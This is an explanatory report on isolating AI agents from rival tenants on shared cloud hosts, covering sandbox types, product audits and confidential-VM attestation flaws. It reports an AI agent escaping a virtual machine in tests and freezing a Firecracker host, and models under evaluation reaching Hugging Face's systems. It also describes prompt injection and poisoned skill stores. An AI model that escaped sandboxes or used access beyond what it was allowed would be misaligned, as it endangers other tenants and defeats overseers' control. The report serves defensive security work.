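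No public count seems to compare such failures with hardware leaks. The nearest figure is from Pirch and colleagues, who report more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws for one agent project, OpenClaw, within about six months of its release. Five were critical and 41 were high-severity. But OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, and most of those flaws need not involve a second tenant, so the number reflects how error-prone new agent software is but doesn't measure how often tenants see each other's data.

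Ordinary bugs in shared services exposed ChatGPT users' data and put about 1,000 Asana customers at risk, while nobody has reported a criminal reading another tenant's data through a processor leak on a public cloud. This may be partly because a company can search its records for replies that went to the wrong account, whereas providers can miss a processor attack, as they did in the Rain tests. Even so, a service bug can expose a whole document at once without rare expertise or a shared host, so Alder's price is more likely to reach Birch through a service bug than through a processor leak.

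## How much each kind of sandbox isolates

Even if every shared service checks its requests correctly, Birch's agent still writes and runs code on a host that may also run Alder's agent. The sandbox has to keep that code away from Alder's files. Programs use requests called system calls to ask the operating system's kernel to open files, send data and start other programs. The kernel controls the whole machine, so code that takes over the host's kernel can reach every sandbox on the host. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of that kernel the agent's code can reach.

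### Five kinds of sandbox

A restricted process is a program that the kernel allows to use only certain files, network addresses and system calls. A container also gives the program its own view of the file system, the network and other running programs, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set to the host. MicroVMs, such as those run by Amazon's Firecracker, and full virtual machines each have their own kernel. A microVM imitates only a few devices, while a full virtual machine imitates a complete computer.

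*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives approximate start-up times for the first four kinds. Docker, which makes widely used container software, quotes Firecracker's specification, which lists a boot time of 125 milliseconds and an overhead of less than 5 megabytes.

| Sandbox | Software shared with neighbours | What must fail before one tenant reaches another | Start-up time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
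| Restricted process | The host's kernel, and any files the rules allow | The rules or the kernel | 6 ms with Sandlock, 30 ms with older tools | Almost none |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel or the software that sets up the container | 300 ms | Little |
| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, through a narrow filter | Usually the user-space kernel, then the filter or the host's kernel | 200 ms | One extra kernel program per sandbox |
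| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the code for a few imitated devices | The hypervisor or a device, and often a filter around them | 100 to 125 ms | Under 5 MB, plus the memory assigned to the guest |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and the code for many imitated devices | The hypervisor or any of the devices | Usually seconds or more | The most, because it runs a complete operating system |

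The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest, although a full virtual machine can be weaker than a microVM.

Better isolation doesn't always mean a slower start. In Wang and Zheng's comparison, Firecracker starts in about a third of the time a Docker container takes, although the two figures may not cover the same work. Sandlock, their own design, starts fastest because it adds neither a kernel nor a disk image. But it relies completely on the host's kernel, and they exclude kernel flaws and side channels from their threat model. That exclusion is reasonable on a developer's own computer, which they designed Sandlock for, but not on a host that Alder shares with Birch.

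Start-up time matters most when every command gets a new sandbox. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend nine seconds of each minute starting Docker containers, compared with about 0.2 seconds for Sandlock. If the platform starts one microVM for the whole session, the agent waits only once, for about a tenth of a second. A platform could use both, with a microVM around the session and a restricted process around each command. The command that reads a stranger's tender attachment could then run without network access, and any network use could be left to a command that can't open the attachment.

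Firecracker's memory overhead of 5 megabytes is also small compared with what the guest needs. Microsoft's smallest sandbox for hosted agents has half a gigabyte of memory, so Firecracker would add about 1%.

#### Which routes a sandbox blocks

| Route | Restricted processes and containers | User-space kernels | MicroVMs and full virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing a shared resource | Often leave the kernel's activity records visible | Hide most of these records | Hide nearly all of them |
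| Interfering with a shared resource | Only with limits on processor time, memory and number of programs | Same | Cap processors and memory, but disks and network links need their own limits |
| Crossing an isolation boundary | Weakest barrier | Stronger barrier | Strongest barrier if there are few devices |
| Misusing a shared service | No protection | No protection | No protection |

None of the five kinds of sandbox removes the processor leaks described earlier, which can cross even a microVM's boundary. A stronger sandbox therefore helps most against escapes.

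### Why imitated devices matter

A virtual machine's disk and network card usually exist only in software. When the guest sends a request to one of these devices, a program on the host reads the request and carries it out. The guest controls what the request contains, so if the host program mishandles a malformed request, the guest may be able to take control of that program, which runs outside the sandbox.

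Each imitated device therefore adds host code that must process an attacker's data safely. QEMU, which VMScape targeted, can imitate many devices so that it can run almost any operating system. Firecracker imitates only the few that a short-lived cloud workload needs. Both run virtual machines, but Birch's code has far fewer chances to exploit a mistake in Firecracker.

In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported that an AI agent had broken out of a general-purpose virtual machine in tests. The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker but froze the host, which on a shared machine would have stopped every tenant's work. Trail of Bits says the agent might have escaped with more time.

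The testers recommend virtualisation software that is built for security and exposes as little code as possible, on a system that receives updates quickly. They also recommend logging, active monitoring, and giving agents only the network access, credentials and features they need. They suggest limiting how long an agent can run and starting each job in a clean environment.

### Five products compared

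Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run code written by agents. They tested all five on the same physical server with default settings and studied the public records of each product's engine, the underlying software that isolates the code.

They measured six things: how much of the host a sandbox exposes, which details of the host it reveals, which extra protections an operator can add, which security flaws the engine has had, how quickly the product adopts fixes, and how thoroughly the engine's developers test it by fuzzing. Fuzzing means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks.

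| Measurement | Arrakis | E2B | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of sandbox | MicroVM | MicroVM | MicroVM | User-space kernel | Container |
| Engine | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker | libkrun | runsc | runc |
| Different host system calls seen in the heavier test | 8 | 13 | 25 | 41 | 62 |
| Risky kernel features within reach, of 14 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Host details revealed, of 28 checks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
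| Protections an operator can't add, of 6 tested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Engine flaws published in 24 months | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Of those, possible escapes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Age of engine version or update pattern | Unchanged for 471 days | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted | Updated every 1 to 3 months | Current | Current |
| Public fuzzing of the engine | Tests exist but don't run regularly | None | None | Continuous | Two narrow tests |

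Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that the classes of engine separate cleanly on every architectural measure, while products within a class vary. Their results for host system calls, revealed details and added protections support this, with the three microVMs doing best on each, gVisor next and the Daytona container worst.

The count of risky kernel features doesn't fit the pattern, because Arrakis, a microVM, left more of them within reach than Daytona did. This is partly because code in a microVM normally reaches the guest's own kernel, so a reachable feature doesn't necessarily expose the host. But Arrakis also let ordinary programs in the sandbox use an interface for creating more virtual machines, which gives an attacker more code to target. A product's default settings can therefore undo some of the isolation that its type of sandbox provides.

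Daytona revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, among other details. Two tenants who saw the same numbers would know that they shared a host, so Zhao and colleagues advised providers to hide such details.

Daytona also ran its containers in a privileged mode that switched off several Linux protections, and it gave operators no way to cap the number of programs running in a sandbox. Without a cap, one runaway agent may slow everyone on the host. Daytona now also offers sandboxes that are full virtual machines.

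#### Few flaws and few places to look

A low count of published flaws is hard to interpret. libkrun had none, but it also had no public fuzzing and no published academic study, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its security as unmeasured.

Firecracker had the tightest system call filter of the products whose filters Andronchik and Lokhmakov could read, allowing only 55 calls. Yet both of its published flaws, one in an emulated hardware connection and the other in the tool that confines Firecracker itself, could have let code affect the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that a small exposed surface is necessary but not sufficient, because it limits how much code an attacker can reach but not how many mistakes that code contains.

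Fuzzing helps find those mistakes only if somebody runs it. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing tests, but their automatic checks only confirmed that the tests compiled. A manual audit, rather than fuzzing, found a serious flaw in the emulated disk, which one of the tests covers.

#### Slow patches

Andronchik and Lokhmakov give most weight to how quickly a product adopts its engine's fixes. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always released a fix on the day they disclosed the flaw. gVisor's developers fixed its four most recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public. Most of the delay therefore came from products being slow to adopt the fixes.

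Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, through 12 newer releases. This left two serious flaws unpatched, one of them for at least 90 days after its fix came out. Operators who ran E2B themselves with its default version of Firecracker had gone at least 44 days without the fix for one of the possible escapes. E2B's own hosted service may use another version, but customers can't see which. Daytona had the weakest boundary but up-to-date fixes.

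The kind of sandbox is a poor guide to how well it is maintained. Anyone, including a capable agent, can study a flaw once it is public, so a strong sandbox with an old engine may be easier to escape than expected for its kind.

The study considered one operator running untrusted code on its own machine, and excluded attacks between tenants and leaks through the processor. Its findings on escapes still matter to Alder, because Birch's code usually has to break through the same boundary to reach the host and then Alder's sandbox. The findings don't measure what Birch could learn or disrupt without escaping.

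### Rules for each session

#### One sandbox per session

Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* advises customers to assume that code will use everything it can reach inside its own sandbox. Programs in one container can read the same files and see each other. If Alder put its hundred hauliers' agents in one sandbox, one haulier's agent could read another's prices without exploiting any flaw.

A sandbox for each session prevents this. A single sandbox for a whole tenant uses less memory and has to be started less often, which may suit a firm like Birch that runs only its own jobs. But a prompt injection in one job could expose files from all the others.

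Separate sandboxes help only if each request goes to the right one. AWS also offers an option called Instances, which runs agents on virtual machines in the customer's own account. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, the service checks that a session number has the right format but not that it belongs to the caller. AWS tells customers to take the number from the user's verified login, never from anything the user sends. For high-security services, it recommends a separate AWS identity for each user or group. AWS's logs record the identity and session number together, so Alder could check whether one haulier had entered another's session.

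#### Destruction after use

Destroying a sandbox removes whatever an agent left in memory or on the temporary disk, so none of it can reach the next user. A platform that does this can still start sessions quickly if it keeps a pool of sandboxes that have booted but not been used. Microsoft keeps such a pool for its short code sessions and destroys each session's sandbox after it has been idle for a set time.

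Some platforms destroy the sandbox but keep its files. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosted agents, shuts down a session's computing resources after 15 idle minutes, but it keeps the session's home folder and uploaded files for up to 30 days and restores them when the session resumes. This is convenient for a job that takes a week, such as preparing a bid. However, if a prompt injection plants a harmful script in the home folder, Foundry restores the script too. Restoring only the files the job needs would reduce this risk.

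#### Snapshots and shared disks

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk and often its memory. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* describes turning one prepared sandbox into many copies, each ready in under a second. Sharing these copies across tenants is safe if the snapshot contains only public software. If the platform takes the snapshot after Alder's agent has opened a price sheet, every copy contains Alder's prices.

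Even if a snapshot contains no private files, sandboxes started from it may begin with the same random number generator state. Two tenants could then generate the same secret key unless the software refreshes that state. A platform should take shared snapshots before any tenant's data arrives, refresh the random state in each copy, and never start one tenant's sandbox from another's snapshot.

Shared disks can connect sandboxes that are otherwise separate. Docker lets sandboxes share a store of agent skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse. If one sandbox can write to the store, its agent can change how an agent in another sandbox later behaves, even if that second sandbox can only read the store. Birch could use such a store to change how Alder's agent calculates a price. Each principal needs its own store, or a shared one that no agent can change.

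#### Outgoing network access

Network limits stop a sandbox from reaching its neighbours and internal services, and restrict where it can send stolen data. They would also hinder attacks like the remote-timer test on Cloudflare, which needed an outside program to measure time. Google Cloud's Agent Sandbox blocks network access by default, and customers add the connections they need. Daytona blocks connections between sandboxes unless a customer links them.

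Microsoft lets the customer choose whether to allow or block traffic by default. Microsoft's *Control egress* describes three inspection settings, and only "Full" enforces rules that block traffic. With "None", traffic bypasses the policy. Alder could therefore set the default to "deny" and still leave its agent free to contact any site. InfoQ (2026) reports that when enforcement is on, a proxy outside the sandbox applies the rules, so code inside can't relax them.

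Lists of permitted sites can also be too broad. Docker warns that its default list allows every address under googleapis.com, which covers many services besides AI. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker may control another service at a permitted address. They propose rules that also check the type of web request and the page it concerns. For encrypted traffic, a proxy can make these checks only if the sandbox trusts it to decrypt the connection.

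OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under evaluation had reached Hugging Face's systems over the internet, without needing to share a host with them.

#### No reachable host credentials

An agent's code should never have access to credentials for the host or for the software that controls the host's sandboxes, because those credentials could give it access to every tenant's sandbox. Docker warns that giving a container access to the host's container controls weakens the container's isolation. Some coding agents need to create containers, so Docker gives each agent a microVM with separate container controls inside it.

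Microsoft's proxy can also protect logins for outside services by adding them to outgoing requests, so that they never enter the sandbox. A hijacked agent can still use the service while it runs, but it can't copy the login and use it later.

Microsoft tells customers of its hosted agents not to put secrets in environment variables, which are settings that any code in the sandbox can usually read. But its Sandboxes service can insert credentials as environment variables at start-up. A customer who uses this feature for an important login gives up the proxy's protection.

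On AWS, code in the microVM can read the credentials of the agent's role, so AWS advises customers to give that role no more permissions than the people who can call the agent have. This also limits the damage if the agent becomes a confused deputy.

### What the platforms promise

| Platform | Promised boundary | What the customer must manage or ask about |
|---|---|---|
| AWS agent sessions | One microVM per session | Matching users to sessions, network rules and role permissions |
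| AWS Instances | One virtual machine per session, with no security boundary between agents inside it | Keeping agents that don't trust each other in different sessions |
| Google's Agent Sandbox | gVisor, or Kata Containers, which uses small virtual machines | Whether a reused sandbox can pass from one user to another |
| Microsoft's Sandboxes | One microVM per sandbox | Network rules, snapshots and shared disks |
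| Microsoft's hosted agents | A hypervisor boundary around each session | Secrets, outside tools and saved files |
| Cloudflare's Sandbox | One virtual machine per sandbox | The files, credentials and network access given to the code |
| Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers | A JavaScript engine that keeps scripts apart | Which services and network access each script receives |

How well AWS isolates agents depends on which of the two options a customer chooses. AWS promises that code in an ordinary agent session "cannot access other customers' workloads or escape the VM boundary". With Instances, it warns that agents on the same machine must trust one another, because neither containers nor ordinary processes provide a security boundary there. If Alder moved its hauliers from ordinary sessions to Instances and put them in the same session, it could lose the separation between them.

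Google's Agent Sandbox runs in the customer's own cluster of machines. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* explains that untrusted code running directly in a cluster could interfere with other applications or with the machine itself. If Alder used Agent Sandbox, gVisor would therefore mainly protect Alder's hauliers from one another, and Google's cloud would still have to separate Alder's machines from Birch's.

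Google's overview also says that the system can reuse existing sandboxes, but doesn't explain whether a reused sandbox can go to a different user or how the system cleans it. Operators should find out before using the feature for several principals.

Microsoft (2026) promises "production-proven hypervisor isolation" for every session of a hosted agent. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* promises similar isolation for short code sessions, using the company's Hyper-V hypervisor. InfoQ reports that hosted agents, Microsoft's Sandboxes and the cloud sandboxes for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all run on the same infrastructure. A flaw in that infrastructure could therefore expose all three, although a single repair can also protect them all.

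Cloudflare offers two kinds of sandbox with very different boundaries. One gives each sandbox its own virtual machine, which Cloudflare's *Security model* calls "complete isolation". That overstates the protection if sandboxes share a processor, because of the leaks described earlier. The other, Dynamic Workers, uses isolates, the same method that separates tenants' scripts within one process on Cloudflare Workers. Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* promotes the speed of Dynamic Workers, and customers can block all their internet access.

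According to VentureBeat, Cloudflare admits that isolates are harder to secure than virtual machines and that the JavaScript engine has more security bugs than typical hypervisors. Cloudflare installs fixes for the engine within hours. It also groups scripts by how much it trusts them, so that a new customer's code doesn't run beside a long-trusted customer's code. Like familiarity rules for placement, this grouping would not help if someone hijacked a trusted customer's agent.

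Anthropic's token vault, described earlier, protects logins from Alder's own agent, but it doesn't control which other customers' code may run on the same host. OpenAI's July disclosure concerns an internal test environment and contains no commitment about isolation between paying customers.

AWS accepts responsibility for patching the kernel, while customers must update any container images they supply. But neither AWS nor Microsoft specifies in its guidance on agent sessions and sandboxes how soon it installs a fix or which customers may share a host. Alder could avoid sharing with unknown customers by paying for a dedicated host where the platform allows it, but would still depend on the provider to keep the sandbox software up to date.

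## Encrypted virtual machines and attestation

A dedicated host keeps other customers off Alder's machine, but the provider's hypervisor, a dishonest administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the host can still read everything in Alder's virtual machine. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that encrypts a workload's memory and shields it from the host's software. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. AMD's version of the processor feature is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

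The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back, using a key that the host's software can't read. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hostile hypervisor from rearranging Alder's memory or restoring old contents, so SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The host still schedules the virtual machine and carries its disk and network traffic, so it can delay Alder's agent or shut it down.

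A large model runs mostly on a graphics processor, which needs its own protection. Nvidia's H100 can shield part of its memory and exchange encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, cites tests in which this protection reduced throughput by 4% to 8%.

### What attestation proves

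Alder also needs to know that the protection is on and which program is running behind it. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about both. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial contents, adds the firmware version and signs the result with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. On AMD processors the key changes with the firmware version, so a machine with old, faulty firmware shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one.

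Suppose a grain shipment is too large for Alder or Birch to handle alone, so the two firms consider a joint bid. Each would have to reveal its lowest price, but neither wants the other to see it. They agree on an agent program that compares the sum of the two prices with the customer's limit, answers yes or no, and gives nobody a way to look inside it. Each firm runs a copy in a confidential virtual machine.

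*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes an attestation exchange between a user and an agent platform. Two agents could run the same exchange in both directions:

1. Alder's agent sends Birch's agent a nonce, a random number for one use only.
2. Birch's agent creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. It asks its processor for a report that includes the nonce and a hash of the public key.
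3. Alder's agent checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough, the fingerprint matches the agreed program, and the nonce and hash are correct.
4. The agents swap roles and repeat the first three steps.
5. Each agent combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both arrive at the same secret key and use it to encrypt the prices.

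In simplified form, Birch's report is

$$R_B=\mathrm{Sign}_K\big(m,\ v,\ n_A,\ H(g^b)\big),$$

where $K$ is the chip's signing key, $m$ the fingerprint, $v$ the firmware version, $n_A$ Alder's nonce and $g^b$ Birch's public key. The shared key is $g^{ab}$. The nonce shows that the report is new, and the hash is meant to stop anyone else from attaching Birch's report to a different key.

Alder could check a shared model server in the same way. Tenants normally have to take the provider's word that it separates their prompt caches or uses a separate rounding scale for each token. An attested server could let tenants verify these settings, as long as the fingerprint covers the settings and outsiders can reproduce the fingerprint from published software. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers don't always publish everything that runs beneath a confidential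 virtual machine, and that Microsoft's Azure used to keep one such layer closed.

A fingerprint identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned before the processor measures it will pass attestation.

### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is slow, and AMD's design allows only about 500 per host. Omega, the platform described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (December 2025), runs many agents inside a single confidential virtual machine.

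Omega uses three hardware privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and checks the other software as it starts. The platform software runs at the middle level and manages the agents, storage and graphics processor. The agents and the model server run at the lowest. Each agent has its own memory map and must go through the platform to reach a network, a tool or another agent.

The researchers used a model with 8 billion parameters to compare Omega with three arrangements that give each agent its own environment. The containers and ordinary virtual machines ran without encryption on the graphics processor.

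| Arrangement | Start-up time for an agent | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| One container per agent | About 0.03 s | 20.4 ms |
| One ordinary virtual machine per agent | 6.5 s | 22.7 ms |
| One confidential virtual machine per agent | 18.1 s | 31.8 ms |
| Omega | 0.1 s | 31.3 ms |

Omega also used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential virtual machines. On tasks such as online shopping, each step took 36% longer than with containers and 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines. Attesting the platform, model and agent for the first time took 25.5 seconds in total, but Omega can store most of those results. Attesting each new request and answer took about 0.2 seconds.

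These figures measure Omega's speed, not the strength of its isolation. The researchers tested a prototype that lacked the separate privilege levels and the checked start-up, and estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time. They assume the hardware works correctly, and exclude side channels, physical attacks and denial of service.

If Alder's and Birch's agents shared one Omega machine, the encryption would keep the host out but wouldn't separate the agents from each other. That would depend on Omega's platform software, much as the separation between two containers depends on the kernel they share. A flaw in that software could expose Alder's prices to Birch even if the encryption worked.

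Omega also checks each tool call against rules that the agent can't change. In tests of five kinds of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the rules and never with them. But the researchers wrote the rules with those attacks in mind, and one kind failed only because the test assumed that a user would refuse permission. With the rules on, the best model made the correct tool call for 81% of the poisoned prompts, compared with 99% of clean prompts. A platform could apply similar rules without encrypting anything.

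### What current systems leave open

Forough and colleagues compare seven systems, including Omega, and find that they best protect prompts and models during a single model call. None of the seven fully protects against side channels or stale information, and only one fully protects an agent's memory. Forough and colleagues also report that no deployed framework protects the long-term document stores that agents search.

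Attestation proves which program started but not that its data is current. A dishonest operator could restore Alder's agent from yesterday's saved copy. The agent would still pass attestation, because its code hasn't changed, and would then bid with yesterday's diesel price. Omega gives each entry in an agent's long-term memory a number from a counter that only goes up, so it can detect old entries. Messages and results from other agents need their own checks.

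An operator can also learn from an agent's activity without reading its data. It may see which tools the agent contacts, how often it searches a document store, how much memory it uses and which other agents it talks to. If Alder's agent contacts a grain terminal and then a fuel supplier an hour before a tender closes, the operator can guess what Alder is doing. Preventing this requires disguising the traffic as well as encrypting it.

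The link between the main processor and the graphics processor has a similar weakness. Encryption protects the contents of transfers, but the host may still learn something from their timing and scheduling. Alder also needs proof that both devices are genuine and belong to the same system. Omega provides this by putting a hash of the graphics processor's report into the main processor's report.

Longer chains of agents are harder to check. If Alder's agent verifies a broker's agent, and the broker's agent verifies a customs service, Alder still has no standard way to decide whether to trust the customs service.

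#### Timing signals and misled agents

Encryption protects data in the memory chips, but the processor must decrypt it to compute with it. Confidential virtual machines can still share caches and memory links with neighbours, so a co-resident tenant that times its own work can pick up the same kinds of signal as before. Forough and colleagues note that a language model's memory use follows a regular pattern as it writes each token, and that nobody has systematically studied what this pattern reveals in a protected environment.

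*SKYFALL*, disclosed in November 2026, showed that data left in an AMD processor's cache can leak from a confidential virtual machine to privileged software on the host. An ordinary tenant doesn't have that privilege, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect the virtual machine from host software that does.

Even with encryption, shared model servers are still vulnerable to some of the leaks described earlier. Omega's server combines requests from several agents in one batch, so a shared rounding scale could still let one request affect another. Encryption also cannot stop a misled agent from using its own valid credentials to give data away.

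### When a host can forge the report

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, someone who controls the host's software can forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. Alder could then receive a valid report from a machine that isn't protecting its data.

AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act, because their attack depends on an older one. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* states that firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward prevents the older attack. The update helps an honest operator secure a machine, but it does little for a tenant who distrusts the operator, because the operator chooses the firmware and the attestation report is the tenant's only evidence of that choice. Tenants who rely on attestation to protect them from the provider should avoid Milan, which AMD sells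 as the EPYC 7003 series.

Newer AMD processors have had serious flaws too. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected by a routing flaw of this type. It also lists the firmware fixes from late 2025 and the minimum version that tenants should require in a report. On Milan (EPYC 7003), that requirement offers little protection against an operator who can forge the version. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on SEV-SNP with the same consequences as Fabricked.

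All of these attacks require control of the host. Birch's agent couldn't carry them out from an ordinary sandbox, but it might be able to if it escaped.

### Where the machine stands

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used equipment costing under $1,000 on the memory bus, the link between a processor and its memory, to defeat these protections and extract Intel attestation keys. Intel and AMD both exclude such tampering from the attacks they promise to prevent. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a small device could make protected machines on both companies' processors keep using old data. The processor's encryption could not detect this, because old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the attack could also forge attestation reports.

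A provider's guarded data centre makes this kind of tampering difficult, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. Birch could run the joint-bid program on a server in its own depot, tamper with the memory and still send Alder a valid report.

Location also matters if an attacker can redirect a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption of internet connections. The researchers tested seven ways to tie an attestation report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine after the client had checked a legitimate one. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and the product Contrast.

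The finding also limits what Omega's mathematical proof guarantees. The proof shows that a user who completes Omega's key exchange shares a secret key only with a genuine Omega system. But it assumes that hardware reports are reliable and that Omega has a secure attested connection to the store from which it loads agents and models.

*Proof of Cloud* adds evidence from the provider to the chip maker's report. Cloud servers can use a trusted platform module, which records what software started on a machine and signs the record. Rezabek and colleagues compare this record with the chip maker's report to check that both describe the same virtual machine on the same physical server. Because the provider certifies the module, Alder can confirm that Birch's program runs in that provider's data centre.

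This requires Alder to trust the provider not to tamper with its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from tampering. Their argument is reasonable for a large cloud company that holds two hauliers' prices, but less convincing if a government can compel the company to cooperate. The researchers built their prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. SEV-SNP can't yet support the design fully because it doesn't record software that loads after the virtual machine starts.

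### When the cost is justified

If Alder trusts the provider and worries only about other tenants, an encrypted virtual machine adds a second barrier behind the sandbox. An agent that escaped and took over the host could not read Alder's memory without also using one of the attacks above. But encryption would not prevent leaks through timing signals or attacks through faulty shared services. An 18-second start-up adds 3% to a ten-minute job and nearly doubles a 20-second one, so separate encrypted virtual machines are hard to justify for Alder's routine bids.

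The case for confidential virtual machines is stronger if Alder distrusts the provider, for example because the provider also owns a freight company. The placement rules and sandboxes described earlier don't keep the provider out. Methods that calculate directly on encrypted data could keep it out without special hardware, but Forough and colleagues put their overhead at 100 to 10,000 times that of ordinary computing. Confidential virtual machines have far less overhead, and they protect well against a curious employee who can look at memory but can't alter the host. They protect less well against a determined operator, who could exploit an unpatched flaw or tamper with the hardware.

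Rivals have the best reason to use encrypted virtual machines when they pool data. Neither Alder nor Birch would send its lowest price to a server that the other controls, and an extra 18 seconds hardly matters for an occasional joint bid. Both firms would need to inspect the program, require current firmware on a processor other than Milan, and check where the machines are.

They would also need to consider what the program's answer reveals. If it returned the combined price, Birch could subtract its own figure and learn Alder's. A yes or no would reveal less, but Birch could narrow down Alder's price by asking repeatedly with different figures. The program therefore has to limit the number of attempts and keep the count somewhere an operator can't reset it by restoring an old copy.
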